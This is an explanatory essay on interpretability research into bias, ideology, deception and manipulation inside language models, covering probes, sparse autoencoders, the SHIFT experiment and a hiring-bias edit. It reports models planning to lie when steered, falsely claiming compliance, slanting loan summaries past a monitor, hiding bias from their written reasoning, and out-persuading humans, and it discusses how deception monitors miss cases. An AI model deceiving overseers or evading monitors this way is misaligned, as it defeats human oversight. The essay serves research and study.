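# Whether finding ideology, prejudice and manipulation inside AI models serves catastrophic-risk oversight or mainly present-day fairness

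## What it means to find a social construct inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of neural networks to learn what they have learned and why they behave as they do. Some of this research studies social constructs, which are concepts such as ideology, prejudice, race, gender or manipulation whose content depends on human institutions and judgement. Researchers can train a simple detector on the internal activity of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to tell whether a text leans left or right, or whether a job applicant is a woman. Sometimes they can also change the model's behaviour by editing the activity the detector identified.

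People disagree about what this work is for. Some value it as practice for catching AI systems that deceive their overseers or seek power, because answers about bias are easier to check. Others think a manipulative or secretly partisan model is itself something overseers must catch. Critics see a fairness agenda that draws effort away from catastrophic risk, and some defenders of fairness work reply that fairness is reason enough to do it.

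Much of the disagreement stems from the fact that the same code can produce a detector for race and a detector for lying. The code runs two sets of text through a model, averages the model's internal activity for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a race detector if the sets are applications from Black and White candidates, and a lying detector if they are honest and dishonest statements. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe this subtraction as the standard way to find a concept in a modern language model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also automates the creation of the two sets. A user supplies the name and description of a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (insincere flattery), and the software writes prompts that draw out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference.

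Researchers can use the same code to study race and lying inside a model, but success with race may not tell them much about lying. Knowing what the code computes helps explain why.

### Directions, probes and edits

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries and can be treated as a position in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept appears to vary. Most of the methods below rely on the idea that models represent concepts this way, which is still a hypothesis (the linear representation hypothesis).

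Suppose each activation were a list of three numbers instead of thousands. Two dishonest statements give the activations (4, 2, 5) and (6, 2, 7), which average to (5, 2, 6). Two honest ones give (1, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1), which average to (2, 2, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives the direction, (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0, 0.8).

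The detector scores a new statement by multiplying each activation by its corresponding weight and adding the results. A statement with activations (5, 1, 4) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. The dishonest average scores 7.8 and the honest average 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. The new statement scores above the midpoint, so the detector classifies it as dishonest. All of these numbers would be the same if the four statements were relabeled as applications from two racial groups.

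A probe is any simple classifier that reads a concept off activations in this way. Many researchers fit the weights by training instead of subtracting averages. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, compute a score s = w·h/κ + b, where h is the list of activations, κ is a fixed scaling constant, and training sets w and b. Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), with y = +1 for transcripts that contain a falsehood and y = −1 for the rest. This penalty shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. The language model stays frozen, and the labels y are the only part of the training that specifies falsehood.

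In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% above 7 billion, and passed 90% for versions tuned for reasoning. They also repeatedly removed the direction they had found and searched for another, and counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions depending on the model, so it is imprecise to speak of a single "deception direction".

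Probes read a model's activations without changing them. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Adding two units of the direction above turns (5, 1, 4) into (6.2, 1, 5.6) and raises its score to 8.2. Ablation removes the direction, which here leaves (1.28, 1, −0.96), with a score of zero. Another edit, which Karvonen and Marks call affine editing, moves the score to the midpoint, 5.3, so that the statement looks like neither group. They note that this can disturb the rest of the model less.

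The edits matter because a successful probe shows only that a concept can be decoded from the activations, and the model may never use that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count probing as evidence about mechanism only once researchers use the direction to intervene. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early study that applied one method to honesty, power-seeking and racial bias, sorts experiments by strength. Correlation means predicting the concept from activations. Manipulation means stimulating or suppressing the activity and watching behaviour change. Removing the activity tests whether the model needs it, and putting it back after removing the concept tests whether it is sufficient. Locating a construct takes at least the first two, so researchers must be able to read it from identified activations and change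 behaviour as expected by changing them.

### *Scaling Monosemanticity* and its warning

Probes need labels, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to get around this. An SAE is a second network, trained without labels, that spreads a model's activations over a much larger set of units called features. It then tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and total feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. People or another model then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

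In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which never activated across a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. The named features included ones for slurs, awareness of gender bias, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, "biding time", and treacherous turns, in which someone feigns loyalty until strong enough to drop the pretense. The team listed bias, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking together as safety-relevant.

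Scaling Monosemanticity also used these features to steer Claude, by fixing a feature at a multiple of its highest observed value. With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, a user told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the unedited model claimed to have complied. Turning up a feature for either honesty or internal conflict made it admit the truth. With the gender-bias feature at five times its maximum, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and then explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. It is hard to say whether the feature made the model more biased or made it talk about bias.

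Templeton and colleagues distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world", and noted that a model trained on many stories of betrayal should be expected to have features for betrayal. They also wrote that they had shown only that many features could plausibly be useful for safety, not that any of them are.

Since then, the SAE has remained a way to explore a model but has become less promising as a detector. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with ordinary activations for spotting deception in Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model. The SAE features scored the same or slightly lower on most datasets, though the comparison covered only one layer. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a hidden-role game. The model kept lying about its role even when the experimenters turned deception-labelled features down as far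 as possible. Either the SAE missed the mechanism or the automatic labels were wrong, and the experiment does not show which.

More encouragingly, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identifies a small set of features that switch on or off depending on whether the prompt asks for truth or deception. But these features may be tracking the instruction, and a dangerous model would presumably lie without being told to. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

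### Four things "finding" can mean

The warning about lies also applies to politics. Someone who reports finding ideology or deception in a model may mean that the model represents the concept, that it attributes the concept to a text or a user, that it uses the concept in a decision, or that it has the disposition itself.

The weakest of these claims is that a model represents a social construct. A model trained on a lot of news needs some way to tell a conservative speech from a progressive one, so it is not alarming that researchers can recover it, as *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) does with a partisan direction. A model also needs a concept of deception to follow a detective novel. The treacherous-turn feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a complaint about online platforms that attract users first and add advertising later.

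Attribution means that the model links the concept to a particular person. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tests for this separately. A simulated user reveals a political identity over seven turns, asks a test question, and pushes back on the answer. The user then asks the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10, which checks whether the assistant registered the identity. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) does the same with race and gender, asking the model about the applicant's identity separately from the applicant's quality.

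For deception, attribution might mean marking a witness statement as a lie. A lie detector can mislead its user by responding to lies in the text when the user wanted to know whether the model was lying. *Representation Engineering* reports a related problem, in which an indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless output, suggesting that it might not track intent.

A model can attribute a belief or trait to someone without using it in its decision. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes identity-based flattery as a chain in which the model reads a label such as party membership, infers what such a person would think, and shifts its answer towards that view. If the last step fails, the stereotype is present in the model but doesn't change its answer. A model screening insurance claims could similarly judge a claim dishonest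 and approve it anyway, because its instructions mention only the paperwork. To show that a model uses an attribution, researchers have to change the attribution and see whether the decision changes, as Karvonen and Marks did with race in a hiring task.

Disposition is how the model itself behaves. For ideology, this means the stances it takes when nobody has supplied one. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that prompting changes some stances but not others, and that models tend to favour whichever side of an international dispute speaks the language of the prompt. A leaning that changes with the language is not a stable conviction, but it still affects users. Disposition can also differ from what the model represents internally. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training, the stage that teaches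 a model to behave acceptably, makes a model's outputs look neutral but leaves the partisan structure inside it intact.

Deception as a disposition is harder to define. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another to bring about some outcome. Saying something false by mistake does not count, and they argue that a conditioned reflex does not either. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, with no thought of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably in the same position.

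Researchers can test whether a model intends to deceive by changing what its target believes and seeing whether the model's behaviour adapts. Role-play makes intent even harder to judge, because a model told to play a liar may not intend to fool anyone.

### What oversight and fairness each have to detect

Catastrophic-risk oversight means detecting and correcting AI systems that deceive their overseers, seek power or otherwise threaten very large harm. Overseers are looking for a disposition that the inspected system itself has. Smith and colleagues exclude flattery from their target because developers can measure it from behaviour and train it down, whereas a model that understands its situation might subvert such efforts.

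A monitor fails here when it misses a case, and one miss is enough if the act is serious enough. Too many false alarms also ruin a monitor, because people stop checking them. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, shows that a probe can score well and still miss many cases. Its probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen falsified run outscores a randomly chosen run without falsification about 98 times in 100. When the threshold is set so that 2% of neutral turns raise an alarm, the probe catches 56.8% of falsified runs. At 1%, it catches 18.9%.

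Present-day fairness means preventing unjustified differences in how deployed systems treat people and groups. It is mostly concerned with whether a system uses race, gender or politics in a way that changes what somebody gets. The evidence is a pattern over many decisions, even if no single decision looks wrong. A system fails if a gap in treatment remains between comparable people.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) measures hiring gaps in 29 models as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' hiring rates. If a model hired 27% of disabled applicants and 30% of equally qualified others, the figure would be log(0.27/0.30), or about −0.11, and zero would mean parity. A fairness auditor does not need to show any intent behind the gap. The study found an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones,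 so an auditor cannot assume which group a gap will favor.

One case that Smith and colleagues discuss falls under both definitions. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed it. A fairness auditor would call this a failure regardless of what happened inside the model. An overseer worried about deception needs to know whether the model was hiding information from the monitor or had only picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but they say further investigation would be needed to know.

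## The case that bias is a good test of oversight methods

Someone who knew that the loan summaries were slanted might still have to look inside the model to learn whether it was hiding the slant. Samuel Marks, then an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University and later a co-author of the hiring study described above, argued in 2024 that overseers could face the same problem with dangerous models. He tested a method for looking inside a model on a case of gender bias, and called the result the strongest proof of concept so far for using interpretability to reduce existential risk.

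### Judging how a model reaches its answers

Developers train models to score well on some measure and keep the ones that do. Marks argued that in practice this measure is close to human approval, which a model can win without deserving it. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a model behaves well. For example, developers might judge a model guarding a diamond in a vault by whether the diamond still appears on camera. A model that has learned only to pass that test might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera. Another model might behave well only when it expects scrutiny, like a programming assistant that writes clean code when audited and inserts backdoors the rest of the time.

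Marks did not claim that either kind of model existed, but he put the chance of an existential risk from the camera-tampering kind at 5–10%. He has said that this, more than scheming, is the main problem he wants to solve.

Most proposals for overseeing such models try to get more information from their outputs, for example by having two models debate each other or asking for the work in small steps that people can verify. Marks instead assumed that the good model and the bad model behave alike wherever overseers can check. He conceded that real models would rarely match exactly, and said the assumption mostly reflects how poorly people can judge outputs. If the assumption holds, overseers can tell the models apart only by their internal activity. Marks uses the term "cognition-based oversight" for judging a model by whether it reaches its answers in the intended way.

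### Telling apart classifiers that agree

This is hard to study in a chatbot, because people can always dispute whether two long answers are equally good. Marks therefore used classifiers, which only sort inputs into categories, and posed a problem he called "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers".

Two classifiers perform the same task. They always agree on one part of the input distribution, called the ambiguous set, but can disagree elsewhere, and one is more accurate over the whole distribution. An overseer receives examples from the ambiguous set, can read the internal activity of both classifiers, and has to say which one is more accurate overall. The overseer never gets a labelled example on which the two disagree, because the label would give away the answer.

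The vault example fits this form. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is in the vault, and the other predicts whether the camera shows a diamond. They agree on every record in which the camera works, and those are the only records that people can label with confidence. In a harder version, one classifier predicts whether a statement is true, and the other predicts whether a smart person would believe it. Both give a yes for "Paris is the capital of France", but they may give different answers for a claim about a program too complicated for anyone to check.

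Marks distinguished two levels of difficulty. In the relaxed version, the overseer may look at inputs on which the classifiers disagree but doesn't know which classifier is right. In the hard version, the overseer sees no such inputs. Both versions allow ordinary unlabelled text like that used to train the underlying language model, though this permission was later disputed.

Gender bias is an easy case with the same structure. If every professor in a data set is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier for profession and a classifier for gender give the same answers on that data. Anyone who later obtains biographies of female professors and male nurses can use them to find out which classifier they have.

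### The SHIFT experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built this case from Bias in Bios, an existing collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses. Their balanced set, which they held back to check the result, had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

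They began with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each biography in the ambiguous set, they averaged the activations near the end of the network over all tokens, then trained a linear classifier on these averages to separate professors from nurses. The resulting classifier tracked gender more closely than profession. On the balanced set, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

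The classifier got the profession right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but for only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. These figures can be calculated from its overall accuracy on profession and on gender, because an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender for the first half of the balanced set and wrong about gender for the other half.

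To find out what the classifier relied on, the team trained SAEs on several parts of every layer and measured how much each feature mattered. The measure was

effect = m(x with the feature set to zero) − m(x), where m = −log(probability given to the correct label).

If switching off a feature lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the feature's effect is about 0.4. Switching off so many features one at a time would take too long, so the team estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly m changes as each feature changes. They kept the 67 features with the largest estimated effects.

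A researcher then had to judge whether each of the 67 features was relevant to the task, using the passages on which it was most active and the words whose probability changed most when it was switched off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the team marked it for removal. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it because it bears on profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. Marks has described these 55 as associated with gender.

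They then switched off the 55 features. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and accuracy on gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. With the features still off, they retrained the linear classifier on the same ambiguous data, which raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%. Gender still predicted the training labels perfectly, but the classifier could no longer easily detect it. Marks and colleagues call the procedure SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming.

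| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Restricted to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT, features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
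| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier trained on the balanced set, with all the answers available, reached 93.0%, so SHIFT did about as well as anything could on this model. Choosing the 55 features by their measured effect on the balanced set gave the same accuracy on profession as choosing them by reading, so the human judgements were good. Neurons, the network's basic units, did much worse. When people rated influential units from this task for interpretability from 0 to 100, SAE features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a wider public might have found both harder to interpret.

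The keyword row makes the SAE method look less impressive. The keyword method scores each biography by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those scores alone. It needs no SAE, and it closes about two-thirds of the gap between the original classifier and the best possible one. It does require knowing in advance which words matter, which is easy when the task is to tell nurses from professors.

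SHIFT differs from the stated problem in that the team had only a suspect classifier, with no good one to compare it with. Marks thinks this made the task harder. A commenter raised the more serious objection that the team named the features by reading passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text that presumably includes many male nurses and female professors. If the names depended on such passages, SHIFT solved a problem closer to the relaxed version than to the hard one.

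Marks replied that the biographies in the ambiguous set would have served about as well, because a feature that is active on female pronouns can be recognised in any text. The ambiguous set could not rule out a feature that is active on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought this hypothesis was crazy. He granted that larger models and subtler behaviours might make such hypotheses harder to dismiss. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges the extra unlabelled text and claims only that the team used no extra labels or biographies.

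The reply is convincing for pronouns, but it depends on the features being obvious. Marks himself expects the reading step to fail in harder cases, such as distinguishing a feature that represents truth from one that represents what smart people believe.

Other researchers have reused the test. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traces the same kind of classifier on Pythia-70M with a general-purpose SAE and then with a specialised one. Because the right answer is known, researchers can compare their tools on the same task.

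### Hiring bias that no experimenter planted

Researchers arranged the data to make the SHIFT classifier biased, and the classifier ran on a model far too small to deploy. The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks has neither limitation. They had language models screen 111 real résumés from information technology workers for interviews. They varied only the names and pronouns on each résumé, to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate.

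The study tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B). Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One of these explicitly forbade discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were about 2% or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and text from its public careers page. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2% to 11%. With text from Meta's careers page, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6–9%. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gaps were about 12%, and some single combinations of model, company and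 instruction reached 15%. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

Small changes to the prompt changed the gaps unpredictably. With Meta's text in the prompt, the gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give a short explanation before answering. It came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but gaps of a similar size remained after they deleted it. Text from Palantir for a job in Texas produced the same pattern. The models may have learned to expect screeners at large American technology companies to lean this way, but that would not obviously explain why asking for the top 10% widens the gap.

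The researchers searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no case in which race or gender appeared as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10–11% more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never included identity as a factor.

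One of these résumés described about twenty years of military IT work. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model called the experience transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, the model listed much the same strengths but rejected him, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare the two to tell that something was wrong.

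### The affine edit

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They computed the race and gender directions from an older set of short, machine-written decision scenarios, so the edit had to work on résumés, which were unlike the text used to build it. As before, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. They also divided each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary a lot for other reasons would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1.

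Call this direction u, the two group averages r₊ and r₋, and an incoming list of activations v. For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).

Karvonen and Marks subtracted two corrections of the form (v·u − b)u, one for race and one for gender, at every token and in every layer. As in the earlier example, v·u is the detector score and b is the midpoint.

The earlier example, with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and midpoint 5.3, also works if the two groups are applications from Black and White candidates. Suppose a résumé under one name gives (5, 1, 4), which scores 6.2. That is 0.9 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 0.9 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and leaves (4.46, 1, 3.28). Under another name, the same résumé gives (3.8, 1, 2.4), which scores 4.2. That is 1.1 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 1.1 × (0.6, 0, 0.8). The result is again (4.46, 1, 3.28), so the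 rest of the network receives the same values for both candidates.

This works perfectly only because the two names differed in no other direction. If the second name had also changed the middle number from 1 to 1.5, the edit would have left that difference in place, and the model could still have used it.

Ablation would also make the pair match, but at a score of zero, well below both groups' averages (2.8 and 7.8). In early trials, ablation worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged Gemma-3 so badly that the model stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks think Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason.

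After the affine edit, the remaining gaps on the four open models were typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. This test did not include the commercial models because it requires access to activations.

The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks removed the personal details and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit, which was built from names and explicit labels, shrank that gap. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the researchers treat the success of the race edit as their best evidence that the models were inferring race. Intervening on the activations therefore helped identify the cause of a behaviour.

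The loss in general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3. A 3.7-point drop is large for a model used for more than screening résumés.

The edit also changed overall acceptance rates. The change was at most 1.8 points in the bare setting, but in the realistic setting the smaller Gemma-3's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% and Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks say that these shifts mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the increase for Gemma-3. Raising one group's rate to match the other's moves the average by half the gap, so closing even a 12-point gap accounts for only 6 of the 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone.

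The study also did not test fine-tuning the models to ignore race and gender, a comparison that would matter to practitioners. Its results therefore show that the edit beats instructions, but not that it beats further training. According to the study, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models removed only about half the bias and carried over poorly from one prompt format to another.

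In an appendix, Karvonen and Marks describe an experiment closer to what overseers need, which tested whether a model's internals could predict bias before it appeared in behaviour. They took models that seemed fair under the bare prompt and ranked SAE features by their effect on the decision. Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to show larger gaps under realistic prompts. They call this suggestive at best, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

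### What newer hiring studies add

Much larger behavioural tests from 2026 partly support this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. Of the thirteen models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of these newer models also favoured women.

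The gaps run in the same direction as those in Karvonen and Marks but are much smaller. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. The two studies are compatible because Gao and colleagues gave the company's name, the job title and the location, without any text about company culture or a demand for the top 10%. Their results suggest that a company name alone is not enough to produce gaps of 10 points or more.

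*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, also says that scoring in favour of women is widespread in recent evaluations. It cites one exception, in which ChatGPT followed the gendered wording of job advertisements, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed.

None of these studies examined a model's internals. No one seems to have independently replicated the jump in bias under realistic prompts or the success of the affine edit yet, and both results come from models that have since been superseded. The strongest evidence for bias as a testbed still comes from two papers that share an author.

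### Why bias suits the purpose

Hiring bias is attractive as a test mainly because researchers can easily find out the right answer. If a decision changes when only the name changes, the name caused the change. Researchers don't have to rely on the model's account of its reasoning or on a person's opinion of the candidate. This let Gao and colleagues repeat the comparison more than 24,000 times per model. A researcher who claims to have found and removed the model's use of race can swap the names again and see whether the gap in decisions has closed. To test for deception, researchers would first have to establish what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

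However, the swap measures only the effect of a name on a decision, and a name can also suggest a candidate's age or social class. The swap also does not show which internal mechanism produced the effect.

Another advantage of bias as a test is that researchers don't have to plant it. They often train a model to misbehave in a chosen way and then test whether their tools can find the misbehaviour, as with the loan summaries. Such a model may be unusually easy to interpret because the training was narrow and recent. The hiring gaps appeared in models that companies had already released, and persisted despite instructions written to prevent them. Karvonen and Marks add that developers have given race and gender more attention than most biases. They argue that if even these biases return under a realistic prompt, less scrutinised ones probably persist too.

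The last point is open to challenge. A critic of the study replied that companies face most of their public pressure over discrimination against women and Black people, and may have little reason to correct a tilt the other way. The gap could be a margin of safety that developers left in place. On this view, the bias is a poor stand-in for misbehaviour that developers have tried hard to remove. Gao and colleagues lend the objection some support, since they think the reversal between 2023 and 2024 fits a change in how developers trained models after the initial stage. The bias is still useful as a test if developers caused it by accident, but less so if they intended it, because an overseer is looking for behaviour that the developer does not want.

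The hiring bias also resembles the cases overseers worry about because the model's own explanation omits it. Many developers hope to supervise models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that would have missed this bias. Other work shows that the problem extends beyond hiring. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured eleven kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer yes to both, with a plausible argument each time.

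Résumé screening may make written reasoning look like a weaker check than it is, because a model can reach a yes or no without working anything out in writing. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model can't do without it. But overseers can't count on the reasoning staying readable. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The less overseers can learn from written reasoning, the more they need another check, and methods that read activations are an obvious candidate.

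It is less certain that anyone would act on such a check. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence of a model's bad intentions will persuade people only if it rests at least partly on behaviour. A reading of the model's internals could be enough if it also predicted what the model did. Hiring bias meets this condition because editing the race direction has a predicted effect on interview rates that anyone can measure. The condition is harder to meet in Marks's own problem, which assumes that the good and bad classifiers behave alike on every example the overseer can check. In the SHIFT experiment, a balanced set of biographies later showed that the human judgements had been right, but an overseer facing the real problem would have to decide without such a set.

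## The case that manipulation and hidden loyalty are oversight targets themselves

Marks uses gender bias as practice for catching something worse. Others think overseers should look for certain social constructs for their own sake, because a model that manipulates people or secretly works for a politician is already dangerous. They consider it a mistake to classify manipulation and ideology as fairness issues but deception and power-seeking as catastrophic risks, because deception and power also depend on human relations and norms.

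### Deception as a social concept

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard philosophical definition of deception, which, like Smith and colleagues' definition, requires an intention to cause a false belief. Lying means asserting something false that one does not believe. A footballer who feints to the left deceives a defender without lying. Novelists write falsehoods without lying or deceiving anyone. The same sentence can be a lie in a letter and fiction in a novel because writers and readers share conventions about what counts as an assertion.

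Norms matter even more when developers must decide what to do about concealment they have found. Williams and colleagues imagine researchers finding three circuits, or working parts of a network, that each make the model withhold information. One detects a regulator's test and makes the model hide its ability to write malware. Another makes the model withhold the home addresses of public figures. The third is triggered by a description of sharp chest pain and makes the model send the user to emergency care without offering a diagnosis.

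A tool that looks for concealment might flag all three. Developers should remove the malware circuit and keep the others, but they can't tell which to remove from the activations alone. They have to ask whether the other person had a right to know what was concealed, how much the concealment harms that person, and what the two parties normally expect of each other.

Whether an action counts as power-seeking also depends on norms. A system that copies itself to another server may be making a routine backup if it has permission, and escaping if it does not.

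The argument is right about norms, but deception, unlike an unfair hiring gap, requires an intention, and lying also requires beliefs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions or beliefs. One proposal is to drop these requirements and call a model deceptive if users predictably misunderstand its answers. But then researchers would have less reason to look inside the model, since they could tell whether it was deceptive from its outputs and their effects on users.

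The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann propose a middle position. They argue that information about truth in a model's activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it to guide appropriate behaviour, and that a representation can be more or less belief-like. Interpretability researchers can test whether the model uses the information by editing the activations, as they do with information about race.

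Deception is therefore both a social concept and a central concern of catastrophic-risk oversight. A social concept can be an oversight target, but only if it could plausibly lead to very large harm. The case for that differs between manipulation, ideology and character.

### Manipulation and the evidence on persuasion

A highly persuasive model would give whoever controlled it a lot of influence. A model with goals of its own could use the same skill on its auditors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, raise both possibilities and provide direct evidence that the skill exists. They ran four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

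In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
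|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had paid time for research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI systems in the same experiment.

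The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

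Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were bad at noticing them. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (correlation 0.05).

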